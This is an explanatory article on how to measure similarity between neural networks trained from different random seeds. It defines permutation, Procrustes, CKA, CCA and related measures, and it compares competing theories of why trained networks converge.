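# Training conditions that make independently trained neural networks more similar

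## What it means for two trained networks to be similar

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of ten kinds of object. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps to bring the outputs on example data closer to the right answers. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random weights, usually perform about equally well, but their final weights differ and their inner workings match only in part. How closely they match may depend on the size of the networks, the data and the length of training. The degree of match matters to anyone who studies the inner workings of one network and hopes the findings will hold for another.

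Two networks can match feature by feature, or groups of their features can span similar spaces. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) examined both kinds of similarity in *Convergent Learning*. Two networks' features can span exactly the same space even when no feature in one is identical to any feature in the other. Most disagreements about how similar trained networks are arise partly because researchers measure different kinds of similarity, so the measures need exact definitions.

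### Layers, units and activation vectors

A network computes in stages, its layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced and computes a new list from it. In the simplest design, layer $\ell$ computes

$$z_{\ell+1}=\sigma(W_\ell z_\ell+b_\ell),$$

where $z_\ell$ is the incoming list, $W_\ell$ a table of weights, $b_\ell$ a list of constants, and $\sigma$ a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A common choice of $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. One row of $W_\ell$ together with one entry of $b_\ell$ makes up a unit, or neuron. The unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds its constant and applies $\sigma$. The number of units in a layer is the layer's width.

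Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, apply the same small filter at every position in an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. Li and colleagues count each channel as one unit and treat each position in its grid as a separate sample. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, average over the positions instead. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, keep only the value at the centre of the grid, which requires far less computation.

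To find out what a unit responds to, a researcher runs the network on a fixed set of $n$ inputs and records the unit's output for each. These $n$ numbers form the unit's activation vector. (Some researchers instead use this phrase for the outputs of all units on a single input.) The activation vectors of a layer's $p$ units are the columns of a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. Each row is the whole layer's response to one input and can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Researchers often call this matrix, or the cloud of points it describes, the layer's representation of the inputs.

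The columns also span a subspace, the set of all activation vectors that are weighted sums of them. This subspace matters because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the columns, and every such sum lies in the subspace, however the information is distributed across units.

The random choices in a training run come from a random number generator, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. The seed fixes the initial weights and usually the order of the training data. A cross-seed comparison is between networks that share architecture, data and settings and differ only in seed.

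### Why unit 17 has no counterpart called unit 17

Comparing the two networks weight by weight, or the seventeenth unit of one with the seventeenth unit of the other, fails because the order of units within a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) is arbitrary. Suppose two units in a trained network's hidden layer are swapped, along with their rows in that layer's weight table, their constants, and the two matching columns in the next layer's table. Each sum in the next layer then contains the same terms in a different order, so the network's output is the same for every input.

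Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write the general case with a permutation matrix $P$, a table of zeros and ones that reorders a list:

$$W'_\ell=PW_\ell,\qquad b'_\ell=Pb_\ell,\qquad W'_{\ell+1}=W_{\ell+1}P^\top .$$

Reordering the units within a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function a network computes. Robert Hecht-Nielsen made this observation in 1990. There are about $10^{3498}$ equivalent orderings for a plain network with three layers of 512 units, and about $10^{55109}$ for ResNet50, a widely used image network. Ordinary training doesn't favour any of them, and only the seed determines which one a run reaches. Any sensible comparison of two networks must therefore give the same score regardless of the order of their units.

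### Measures that pair units

Below, $X$ and $Y$ are the activation matrices of two layers on the same $n$ inputs. Researchers first subtract each column's mean, so that a unit's average activity doesn't affect the comparison. For several of the measures, they then find the transformation, from an allowed set, that brings one layer closest to the other, and score the resulting match. A larger set of allowed transformations makes the measure more lenient.

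The strictest measure in common use allows only reordering. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) calls the demand for a one-to-one match between neurons "the most stringent notion of representational similarity". For two layers of equal width $p$, with activation vectors $x_i$ and $y_j$, the permutation score is the average correlation under the best pairing $\pi$:

$$s_{\text{perm}}(X,Y)=\max_{\pi}\ \frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\operatorname{corr}\big(x_i,\,y_{\pi(i)}\big).$$

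Finding the best pairing of units between the two networks is a standard assignment problem, which fast algorithms solve exactly without trying every pairing, which would be infeasible at any realistic width. Correlation does not depend on a unit's scale, so two units match perfectly even if one's responses are always three times as strong as the other's.

Li and colleagues also use a looser procedure, semi-matching, which pairs each unit in the first network with the unit in the second that it correlates with most, even if several units get the same partner. This helps when the networks have different numbers of units for the same job, such as six face units in one and five in the other. One-to-one matching would pair the sixth face unit with an almost unrelated unit.

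Semi-matching has a flaw that matters for any study of size, however. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, construct two small networks with nothing in common and a third, larger one that contains copies of the units of both. Semi-matching from either small network to the large one gives a perfect score. A wide layer thus tends to look similar to everything, simply because it offers more candidates. Their own remedy, soft matching, extends the permutation score to layers of unequal width:

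$$s_{\text{soft}}(X,Y)=\max_{M}\ \sum_{i,j}M_{ij}\operatorname{corr}(x_i,y_j).$$

Here $M$ has no negative entries, each of its rows sums to $1/p_X$, and each of its columns sums to $1/p_Y$, where $p_X$ and $p_Y$ are the two widths. If a layer of three units is compared with a layer of six, each of the three distributes a total weight of one third, and each of the six receives a total of one sixth. These constraints ensure that every unit is used and that the units in one layer cannot all be matched solely to the same unit in the other. When the widths are equal, the score reduces to the permutation score.

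### Measures that compare whole layers

The Procrustes score allows any rotation or reflection of one layer's point cloud. Khosla and Williams give it as a distance, the smallest value of $\|X-YQ\|_F$ over all rotations and reflections $Q$. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) gives the related cosine, which does not depend on overall scale and equals 1 for a perfect match:

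$$s_{\text{Proc}}(X,Y)=\max_{Q}\frac{\langle X,\,YQ\rangle}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}.$$

Here $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the sum of products of corresponding entries, $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which are its stretching factors along its principal directions. Rotations and reflections preserve every distance and angle between inputs, so the Procrustes score compares the shapes of the two clouds and ignores their orientation relative to the unit axes. Every reordering of units is a special case of a rotation or reflection, so if all activation vectors are first scaled to the same length, the Procrustes score is never lower than the permutation score.

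Linear regression goes further and allows any linear map. It predicts every unit of $X$ from a weighted sum of the units of $Y$ and reports the share of variance that the prediction captures:

$$R^2_{\text{LR}}=1-\frac{\min_B\|X-YB\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}=\frac{\|Q_Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}.$$

The columns of $Q_Y$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the same subspace as the columns of $Y$. The right-hand form shows that the score is the fraction of $X$'s variance that lies inside the subspace of $Y$. The score measures prediction in only one direction, and a large layer may predict a small one perfectly while the reverse prediction fails. Kapoor and colleagues interpret permutation, Procrustes and regression scores as measuring, from strictest to loosest, the form of single units, the geometric shape of the layer, and its information content.

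Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats both layers symmetrically. It looks for the weighted sum of units in $X$ and the weighted sum in $Y$ that correlate most strongly, then for the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on:

$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,v_i}\operatorname{corr}(Xw_i,\;Yv_i),\qquad \bar\rho_{\text{CCA}}=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i ,$$

with $p$ now the smaller of the two widths. In practice one rescales each layer until all its directions have equal variance and then reads the correlations off a singular value decomposition of the covariances between the two layers. Because of that rescaling, CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear transformation of either layer, including one that stretches some directions a thousandfold.

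Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should ignore invertible linear transformations. The argument for ignoring them is that the next layer's weights can undo any such transformation, so it makes no difference to how the network works. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) reply in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that these transformations do affect how the network learns, because gradient descent, the usual training method, makes its earliest progress along directions of large variance. They also prove that any measure that ignores these transformations gives all layers the same score once the layers have at least as many independent directions as there are test inputs. CCA is such a measure, so it would be useless for comparing layers of 4,096 units on a test set of 2,000 images.

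Morcos and colleagues object to something else, the plain average over $\rho_i$, which gives a direction with almost no variance the same say as a dominant one. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), an earlier variant, discards the low-variance directions before the comparison. Their own projection-weighted version, PWCCA, keeps a weighted mean:

$$\rho_{\text{PW}}=\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i,\qquad \alpha_i\propto\sum_j|\langle h_i,\,x_j\rangle| ,$$

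where $h_i$ is the $i$-th canonical direction in $X$, scaled to length one, and the weights $\alpha_i$ sum to one. A direction counts for more if the original units overlap with it more. The weights come from $X$ alone, so exchanging the two layers can change the score. Morcos and colleagues usually report one minus this value, as a distance, and in their graphs a lower number means more similar networks.

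Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for this purpose, avoids matching directions at all. It starts from the table $XX^\top$, which holds the dot product between every pair of inputs and so records which inputs the layer places close together. It does the same for $Y$ and takes the cosine between the two tables:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

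This is the linear version of CKA; others replace the dot product with a different measure of closeness. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA is equivalent to a CCA that weights each pair of principal directions by the product of their variances, so a few high-variance directions can largely determine the score. CKA comes last here because its formula is easiest to read beside that of CCA, but it belongs next to Procrustes, since rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling leave it unchanged, while stretching some directions more than others changes it.

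Nearest-neighbour overlap also starts from which inputs lie close together, but uses much less of that information. For each input $i$, take the set $N_k^X(i)$ of the $k$ inputs closest to it in the first layer and the corresponding set $N_k^Y(i)$ in the second, and count how many the two sets share:

$$s_{\text{NN}}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)\big| .$$

A score of 1 means that every input has the same $k$ neighbours in both networks, and 0 means that no input shares any. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses that the score depends only on which inputs are neighbours, so their distances may differ between the networks. The score also depends heavily on $k$ and the test set. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that, with $n$ test inputs, the score trivially reaches 1 as $k$ approaches $n$, and that even at small $k$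 two unrelated layers score about $k/(n-1)$ by chance.

Reordering the units changes none of these scores. The table lists what else each one disregards.

| Measure | Further changes that leave the score as it is | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation score, soft matching | Rescaling any single unit by a positive factor | Unit |
| Procrustes score | Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling | Subspace |
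| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling | Subspace |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | The same, plus any distortion that keeps each input's neighbours | Subspace |
| Linear regression | Any invertible linear map of the predicting layer; rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling of the predicted one | Subspace |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map of either layer | Subspace |
| PWCCA | Any invertible linear map of the second layer; uniform rescaling of the first, whose units set the weights | Subspace |

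Procrustes, CKA and neighbour overlap count as subspace measures here because none of them requires an individual unit in one network to match a unit in the other. The label is slightly loose, because they also depend on how the inputs are arranged within the subspace.

### Two units, turned by 45 degrees

A two-unit example shows how much the two levels can differ. Network A has a layer with two uncorrelated units of equal variance, $a$ and $b$. The corresponding layer of network B has the units $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. On four inputs, the activation vectors might be as follows.

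| Input | $a$ | $b$ | $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ | $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Network A places the four inputs at the corners of a square, and network B places them at the corners of the same square, rotated by 45 degrees and mirrored. Unit $a$ has a correlation of $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ with each of B's units, $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. Unit $b$ has a correlation of 0.71 with the first and −0.71 with the second. The best pairing therefore matches $a$ with the second and $b$ with the first, which gives a permutation score of 0.71.

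Every other measure gives a perfect 1. Procrustes does so because a single reflection maps one square onto the other. For CKA, the numerator $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2$ and the product in the denominator are both 32. Regression, CCA and PWCCA give 1 because each of A's units is an exact weighted sum of B's units. The nearest-neighbour measure gives 1 because each of the four inputs has the same two nearest neighbours in both networks. For input 1, these are inputs 2 and 3.

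Both answers are valid for different purposes. The two layers should be treated as identical when the question is what the next layer can compute, but not when the goal is to find the same detector in both networks. Only a unit-level measure would show whether trained networks have privileged axes, meaning that they share their unit directions more closely than randomly rotated networks do.

Stretching produces the opposite pattern. Let network C have the units $a$ and $3b$. Its units pair perfectly with those of A, so the permutation score is 1, as are the regression and CCA scores. But stretching turns the square into a long rectangle, which lowers the Procrustes score to 0.89 and CKA to 0.78. A measure that is stricter than another in one respect can be looser in a different respect, so a similarity score means little unless the measure is named.

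### Similar representations and similar outputs

All these scores compare activations inside the networks. Two networks can also be similar in their outputs, which *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls functional similarity. Outputs are easier to compare than activations because their order has a fixed meaning. If the third output is the probability of "dog" in one network, it is also the probability of "dog" in the other. The scores above would be misleading for outputs, because a score that ignores reordering would treat a network that labels every dog a cat and every cat a dog as identical to a correct one.

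Two networks with the same accuracy can still give different outputs. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on up to 20% of them, if they never make mistakes on the same input. Agreement also depends on the test set, because networks that agree on easy inputs may disagree on unusual ones.

According to Klabunde and colleagues, two networks that give different outputs must also have different representations at some layer, unless the final output layer explains the whole difference. Networks that give identical outputs can still have different representations in their intermediate layers.

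*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves that networks with identical outputs can have very different hidden activations, even when they have only two layers of weights and no nonlinear function, $\hat y=W_2W_1x$. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, leaves the output unchanged but can stretch and shear the hidden activations. The hidden layer can also carry information about the input that is irrelevant to the task, provided that the output weights cancel it. Then even the subspace that the activations span changes, and CCA falls as well. In one demonstration, a network that places items correctly in a hierarchy has hidden activations that trace the outline of an elephant.

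However, the solutions to the task with the smallest possible sum of squared weights all have hidden layers that are identical up to rotation and reflection. Any two of them would receive perfect Procrustes and CKA scores, though not necessarily a high permutation score. Braun and colleagues also show that robustness to noise in the weights forces a network into this group, while low error on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not.

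*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. The paper catalogues weight changes that leave the network's function unchanged. These affect the hidden layer in only three ways: they add units whose effects on the output cancel, duplicate existing units, or rescale units. Each of these can alter CKA. The table of dot products is a sum with one term per unit, so a duplicated unit counts twice, even if the two copies split the original's outgoing weight so that the output stays the same. Tripling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by three also preserves the output, and this is the step from network A to network C above.

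A network with more spare units has more room for such variation, so symmetry alone gives no reason to expect wide networks to resemble each other more than narrow ones. If wide networks are more similar, it must be because of which of the many equivalent solutions training reaches.

### What differs between the networks

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses the term representational alignment for how closely the internal representations of any information-processing systems agree, whether those systems are two people, a brain and a machine, or two very different machines. A cross-seed comparison is the narrowest case and the easiest to interpret. Both networks have the same layers, so each layer has an obvious counterpart, and any difference between them must come from the random choices that the seed controls.

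When two networks have different architectures, a layer in one may have no obvious counterpart in the other, as with layer 30 of a 50-layer network and any layer of an 18-layer one. Kapoor and colleagues therefore compare every layer of one architecture with every layer of the other. Layer widths also differ, which rules out strict one-to-one pairing of neurons, so these comparisons use soft matching instead.

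Models of different modalities, such as a language model and an image model, do not share inputs, so researchers compare them on matched pairs of inputs. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues feed pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then check whether pictures that are neighbours in the vision model have captions that are neighbours in the language model. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) writes the formulas for CKA and neighbour overlap directly in terms of such pairs. The mathematics stays the same because both measures need only the relations among inputs within each model. But the score also reflects how much a caption reveals about its picture.

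The same caution applies within one modality when models differ in several ways at once. Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models with different architectures, training objectives and datasets. If the better models in such a collection are more alike, the reason could be their size, shared data or shared design. Cross-seed experiments can separate these causes by changing one condition at a time and training several seeds under each setting.

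## Three accounts of why trained networks resemble each other

Which training conditions are worth varying depends on why trained networks resemble each other, which researchers explain in three ways. On the constraint account, hard tasks, large capacity and plenty of data leave few good solutions, so better networks are more alike. On the early-shaping account, the statistics of the inputs and the architecture produce most of the similarity early in training, well before performance peaks. On the residual-difference account, real differences remain after training, and common measures hide them or overstate the trend towards similarity. The researchers don't use these names, and several would accept parts of more than one account.

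### Hard tasks leave few solutions

The constraint account grew out of a surprising result in neuroscience. Convolutional networks were trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and their activations predicted how neurons in a monkey's visual system respond to images better than earlier models did. The training used no brain data, and the researchers fitted only a linear map from units to neurons afterwards. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that such a match would be extremely unlikely unless the task forces any system that solves it into a similar form. Their argument is about brains, but it should apply at least as well to two networks that differ only in seed.

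They picture all possible weight settings as a landscape in which height stands for performance. If the landscape has a single peak, all good solutions resemble each other, but if it has many scattered peaks, the solution a system reaches depends largely on accidents of its history. Their contravariance principle is that the set of solutions shrinks as the task gets harder. For example, there are far more ways for a network to tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background than to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in real photographs.

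Cao and Yamins call task A harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B. The solutions to A are then a subset of the solutions to B ($S_A\subseteq S_B$), so A can't have more solutions than B. They acknowledge that this is a tautology. Their substantive claim is that two systems from the smaller set will be more alike in the respects that matter for the task.

That step is plausible but doesn't follow from the definition. The maximum dissimilarity between two networks in $S_A$ can't exceed the maximum in $S_B$, but the average can. If the easy task admits a large cluster of similar networks and a few outliers, and the harder task rules out the cluster, the remaining networks are less alike on average. Difficulty also restricts only what a network computes, so hidden layers can still differ. Cao and Yamins offer the principle as a heuristic and don't claim that any task has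 a unique solution. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) have since proved a version of the principle for minimal networks on sufficiently hard tasks, and their result extends even to single units.

Cao and Yamins remark in a footnote that shrinking a network is another way to constrain it, and that their approach should work best with networks just large enough for the task. Taken alone, the contravariance principle therefore suggests that wide networks should be less alike, because they have spare capacity.

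### Why larger networks might converge anyway

Huh and colleagues accept the contravariance principle but expect larger models to be more alike. They start from the usual description of training as a search for

$$f^*=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim\text{data}}\big[\mathcal L(f,x)\big]+\mathcal R(f).$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the set of functions the network can represent, $\mathcal L$ is the loss (the error that training reduces), and $\mathcal R$ is any preference for some functions over others. They find a reason for convergence in each part of the formula.

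The argument from many tasks concerns the data and the loss. Every training example and every objective constrains the representation. Fewer representations work for all $N$ tasks than for a smaller selection of them, because any representation that works for all $N$ also works for the selection. A model trained on internet-scale data is subject to very many constraints, and some objectives, such as predicting the next word of arbitrary text, contain many tasks at once. Huh and colleagues add that the smaller set of solutions should also generalise better, so that models trained on more data capture more of the process that generated it.

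The argument from capacity concerns the size of $\mathcal F$. Suppose one representation is the best possible for a given objective, and there is enough data to identify it. Two small networks may both be unable to represent it, and so learn different approximations. Larger networks are more likely to be able to represent it, so they should both learn it, even if their architectures differ. This works only if the best representation is close to unique and training can find it. If many representations are equally good, enlarging $\mathcal F$ only adds to the number that training could find.

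Huh and colleagues ask what would stop a model with a billion parameters from learning an overly complicated representation that no other model shares. Their answer is a bias towards simple solutions, which belongs to $\mathcal R$. Designers often add such a bias on purpose, for instance through weight decay, which penalises large weights, but deep networks also seem to favour simple fits without it. Huh and colleagues suppose that the bias grows stronger with size. The whole case for convergence with size depends on this premise, but a preference for simple functions doesn't imply a preference for simple representations, because a network can compute a simple function through a complicated hidden layer.

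They also work out one idealised case in which the optimum is known. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and learns to tell those that occurred close together in time from those drawn at random. At the optimum, the dot product of its representations of two observations is, up to a constant,

$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a\mid x_b)}{P(x_a)},$$

where $P$ refers to occurring close together. The right-hand side, called pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often the two observations occur together than chance would produce. If pictures and captions both recorded every event without loss, the quantity would be the same for both, and networks trained on either would reach the same table of dot products. Their CKA and Procrustes scores would then be 1. Their units could still differ by any rotation, so even this ideal case gives no reason to expect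 matching units.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions leave out much of what a picture shows. They also limit their argument to systems trained for many tasks, since a narrow task may allow shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of the world.

### When equal outputs force matching representations

Theoretical guarantees of convergence under realistic assumptions are still lacking, as Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, point out. The nearest thing to one is a theorem about the last hidden layer, which Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove for any model of the form

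$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}.$$

The vector $f(x)$ holds the $M$ outputs of the last hidden layer for input $x$, and $g(y)$ holds the output weights for label $y$. Most image classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. In a language model, $x$ is the preceding text and $y$ is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

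Suppose a second network, with $f'$ and $g'$, gives exactly the same probabilities for every input. Then the ratio between the probabilities of any two labels $y_A$ and $y_B$ is also the same in both networks. In that ratio the sums in the denominators cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

$$\big(g(y_A)-g(y_B)\big)^\top f(x)=\big(g'(y_A)-g'(y_B)\big)^\top f'(x).$$

Now choose $M$ such pairs of labels and collect the difference vectors as the columns of two square matrices, $L$ and $L'$. The $M$ equations become $L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x)$. If both matrices are invertible,

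$$f(x)=A\,f'(x),\qquad A=(L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top .$$

The matrix $A$ is the same for every input, so a single linear transformation maps one network's last hidden layer to the other's. Roeder and colleagues call this linear identifiability.

The matrices are invertible only if the labels supply $M$ independent difference vectors, a requirement known as the diversity condition. Meeting it requires at least $M+1$ labels. GPT-2 easily has enough labels, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and, in its smallest version, 768 units in the last hidden layer. A classifier with ten classes can meet the condition only if its last hidden layer has at most nine units, but ordinary image classifiers have hundreds of units in that layer.

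Under these conditions, CCA and linear regression give a perfect score. Procrustes and CKA scores may still be lower, because $A$ can stretch some directions more than others. The theorem implies nothing about single units and does not cover earlier layers.

Roeder and colleagues tested how closely real training approaches this ideal. In a toy problem with 18 classes and a two-dimensional last layer, networks trained from two seeds reached an almost perfect CCA score after about 4,000 training steps. They also used SVCCA to compare four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, and found that the last hidden layers were much more strongly correlated across models than three earlier layers were. This fits the theorem, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply because the four models differ in size and don't give identical outputs.

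### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

No two separately trained networks of realistic size give exactly the same probabilities. One might hope that nearly equal outputs bring nearly matching representations, but Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that this fails for the most natural measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

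$$d_{\text{KL}}(p,p')=\mathbb E_x\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)} .$$

However small a divergence one demands, there are two models that meet it and whose last hidden layers are far from any linear relation.

In a two-dimensional version of the construction, the output vectors $g(y)$ all have length $\rho$ and point in different directions around a circle, and the inputs of each class form a cluster near the vector for their label. The second network arranges the same labels around the circle in a different order and moves each cluster along with its label. Both networks then choose the same label for every input and disagree only about the ranking of the other labels. As $\rho$ grows, the chosen label takes nearly all the probability, so the disagreement about the rest adds little to the KL divergence, but the hidden layers don't change. When Nielsen and colleagues raised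 $\rho$ from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA correlation stayed at 0.001 or below.

The standard training loss rewards the same kind of closeness. When each input has one correct label, two networks can both get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have unrelated last layers.

Something similar happened in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a last hidden layer of only two dimensions. In one network the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean CCA correlation was only 0.55. This example is weaker than the theorem because the networks' outputs weren't close, with a KL divergence of about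 1.1. It shows that networks can perform equally well while arranging the classes differently, though in a layer far narrower than usual.

A stricter distance restores the guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues call it the log-likelihood variance distance. It compares logarithms of probabilities, so a fall from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-9}$ counts as much as a fall from 0.1 to 0.0001. Its central ingredient is

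$$\max_y\ \operatorname{sd}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p)}-\frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p')}\right],\qquad \psi(y;p)=\operatorname{sd}_x\big[\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y_0\mid x)\big],$$

where $\operatorname{sd}_x$ is the standard deviation over inputs and $y_0$ a fixed reference label. A matching term takes the standard deviation over labels for selected inputs, and the distance is the largest of these and a few minor terms. If it is at most $\varepsilon$, and some conditions like diversity hold, then the dissimilarity between the two networks' representations is at most $2M\varepsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1.

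The bound is loose and is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for a two-dimensional layer but about 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. Even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for it to apply. The training loss only weakly constrains the probabilities of very unlikely labels, so good performance alone won't bring networks close in the stricter sense. If larger or better networks do become close in that sense, there must be another cause, such as the simplicity bias that Huh and colleagues assume.

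### Shared inputs and architecture do the work early

Kapoor and colleagues object to the constraint account because similarity appears early in training. In their experiments, networks reached most of their eventual similarity within the first epoch, one pass through the training data, when accuracy was still far below its final level. If networks became alike because few solutions perform well, similarity should keep growing as performance improves. They therefore reject both the contravariance principle and the argument from many tasks as the main explanation, and instead credit shared input statistics, the biases of the architecture and the early dynamics of training.

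The early layers of image networks illustrate the idea. All photographs share regularities, such as edges and smooth patches, and a convolutional layer has to represent them with small filters. Even before training, these layers compute nearly linear functions of the input, so they are already similar across untrained networks. Labels don't seem to be necessary for the later rise in similarity, since Kapoor and colleagues saw the same early pattern in networks trained without them.

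A two-layer linear network, $\hat y=W_2W_1x$, shows how shared data can pull different seeds in the same direction. With squared error as the loss, gradient descent changes the first layer in proportion to

$$W_2^\top\big(\Sigma_{yx}-W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx}\big).$$

The data enter this expression only through $\Sigma_{xx}$, which describes how the inputs vary together, and $\Sigma_{yx}$, which describes how the targets vary with the inputs. Both are the same for every seed. But $\Sigma_{yx}$ depends on the targets, so the task can influence training from the first step, and similarity that appears early may still be partly due to the task. One epoch of ImageNet, the main dataset in these experiments, also contains more than a million photographs, enough for a network to learn a good deal about the task.

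Architecture alone can't explain much of the similarity in deeper layers. During training, the average Procrustes score rose to nearly six times its initial value in the deeper half of the ImageNet networks, and to about two and a half times in the earlier half. Kapoor and colleagues say they haven't established when in the first epoch the convergence happens and have no full theory of why it does. They also say their measures may miss slow changes later on.

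Early shaping doesn't strictly contradict Cao and Yamins, who accept that systems may share a feature because of the path they took rather than because the task required it. Two networks trained from different seeds with the same architecture and data share an unusually large part of that path.

### Equal performance leaves room for different internals

The residual-difference account starts from the many networks that compute the same function. In the two-layer linear network, as Braun and colleagues found, robustness to noise in the weights narrows the choice of hidden layer, while robustness to noise in the inputs and low error on new data do not. The reason shows in the expected loss of a network that has already solved its task. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the inputs gives

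$$\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\|W_2W_1\|_F^2+\text{constant}.$$

The noise's effect depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which is the function the network computes, so the noise is equally harmful to all networks with the same function.

Noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise, and $P$ training examples collected as the columns of $X$, the expected loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2P}\big(\|W_1X\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2+\text{constant}\big).$$

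$W_1X$ is the table of hidden activations, so the noise penalises some hidden layers more than others. The solutions that minimise this loss all have the same hidden layer, up to rotation and reflection. This is also true of the solutions with the smallest weights, and the two groups of solutions are the same if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Nonlinear networks can also produce the same outputs from different hidden activations. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until its hidden activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. In another test with eight seeds, they rescaled units, duplicated them or added useless ones without changing the networks' outputs. The altered networks had the same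 test error as the originals, but their error rose faster when they added noise to the weights.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the elephants, which took a special optimisation procedure to create. After training from small initial weights, the digit network had an orderly hidden layer, with images of the same class close together. Braun and colleagues accept that gradient descent may favour solutions with small weights, and that this could explain much of the similarity between trained networks. But they argue that such a preference is a property of the training method, which researchers would have to establish case by case. The residual-difference account comes closest to the constraint account here, since the simplicity bias that Huh and colleagues rely on could be such a preference.

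The second part of the account concerns measurement. Braun and colleagues moved networks at random among solutions to the same task and compared their hidden layers by linear regression. The scores depended mainly on the type of solution and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. Hidden layers that carried extra, irrelevant information predicted other layers well, even those of networks with a different function, because they gave the regression more directions to predict from. A network with the smallest possible weights and one with the greatest robustness to weight noise can compute the same function but arrange the inputs differently in their hidden layers.

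A wide layer also offers more directions to predict from, so a regression score may rise with width even if the networks are not otherwise becoming more similar. Measures can also err in the other direction, as when a score levels off while the representations continue to change.

### Where the predictions part

A rise in similarity with width would not show which account is right. The constraint account predicts the rise only when combined with the simplicity bias. The early-shaping account can also predict it, because wide networks should be more alike from the start of training. The dot product between two inputs in a random layer is a sum over units, and its average per unit depends less on the particular random draw when there are more units. On the residual-difference account, much of the rise could disappear once researchers correct for the score that unrelated layers of the same width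 would get.

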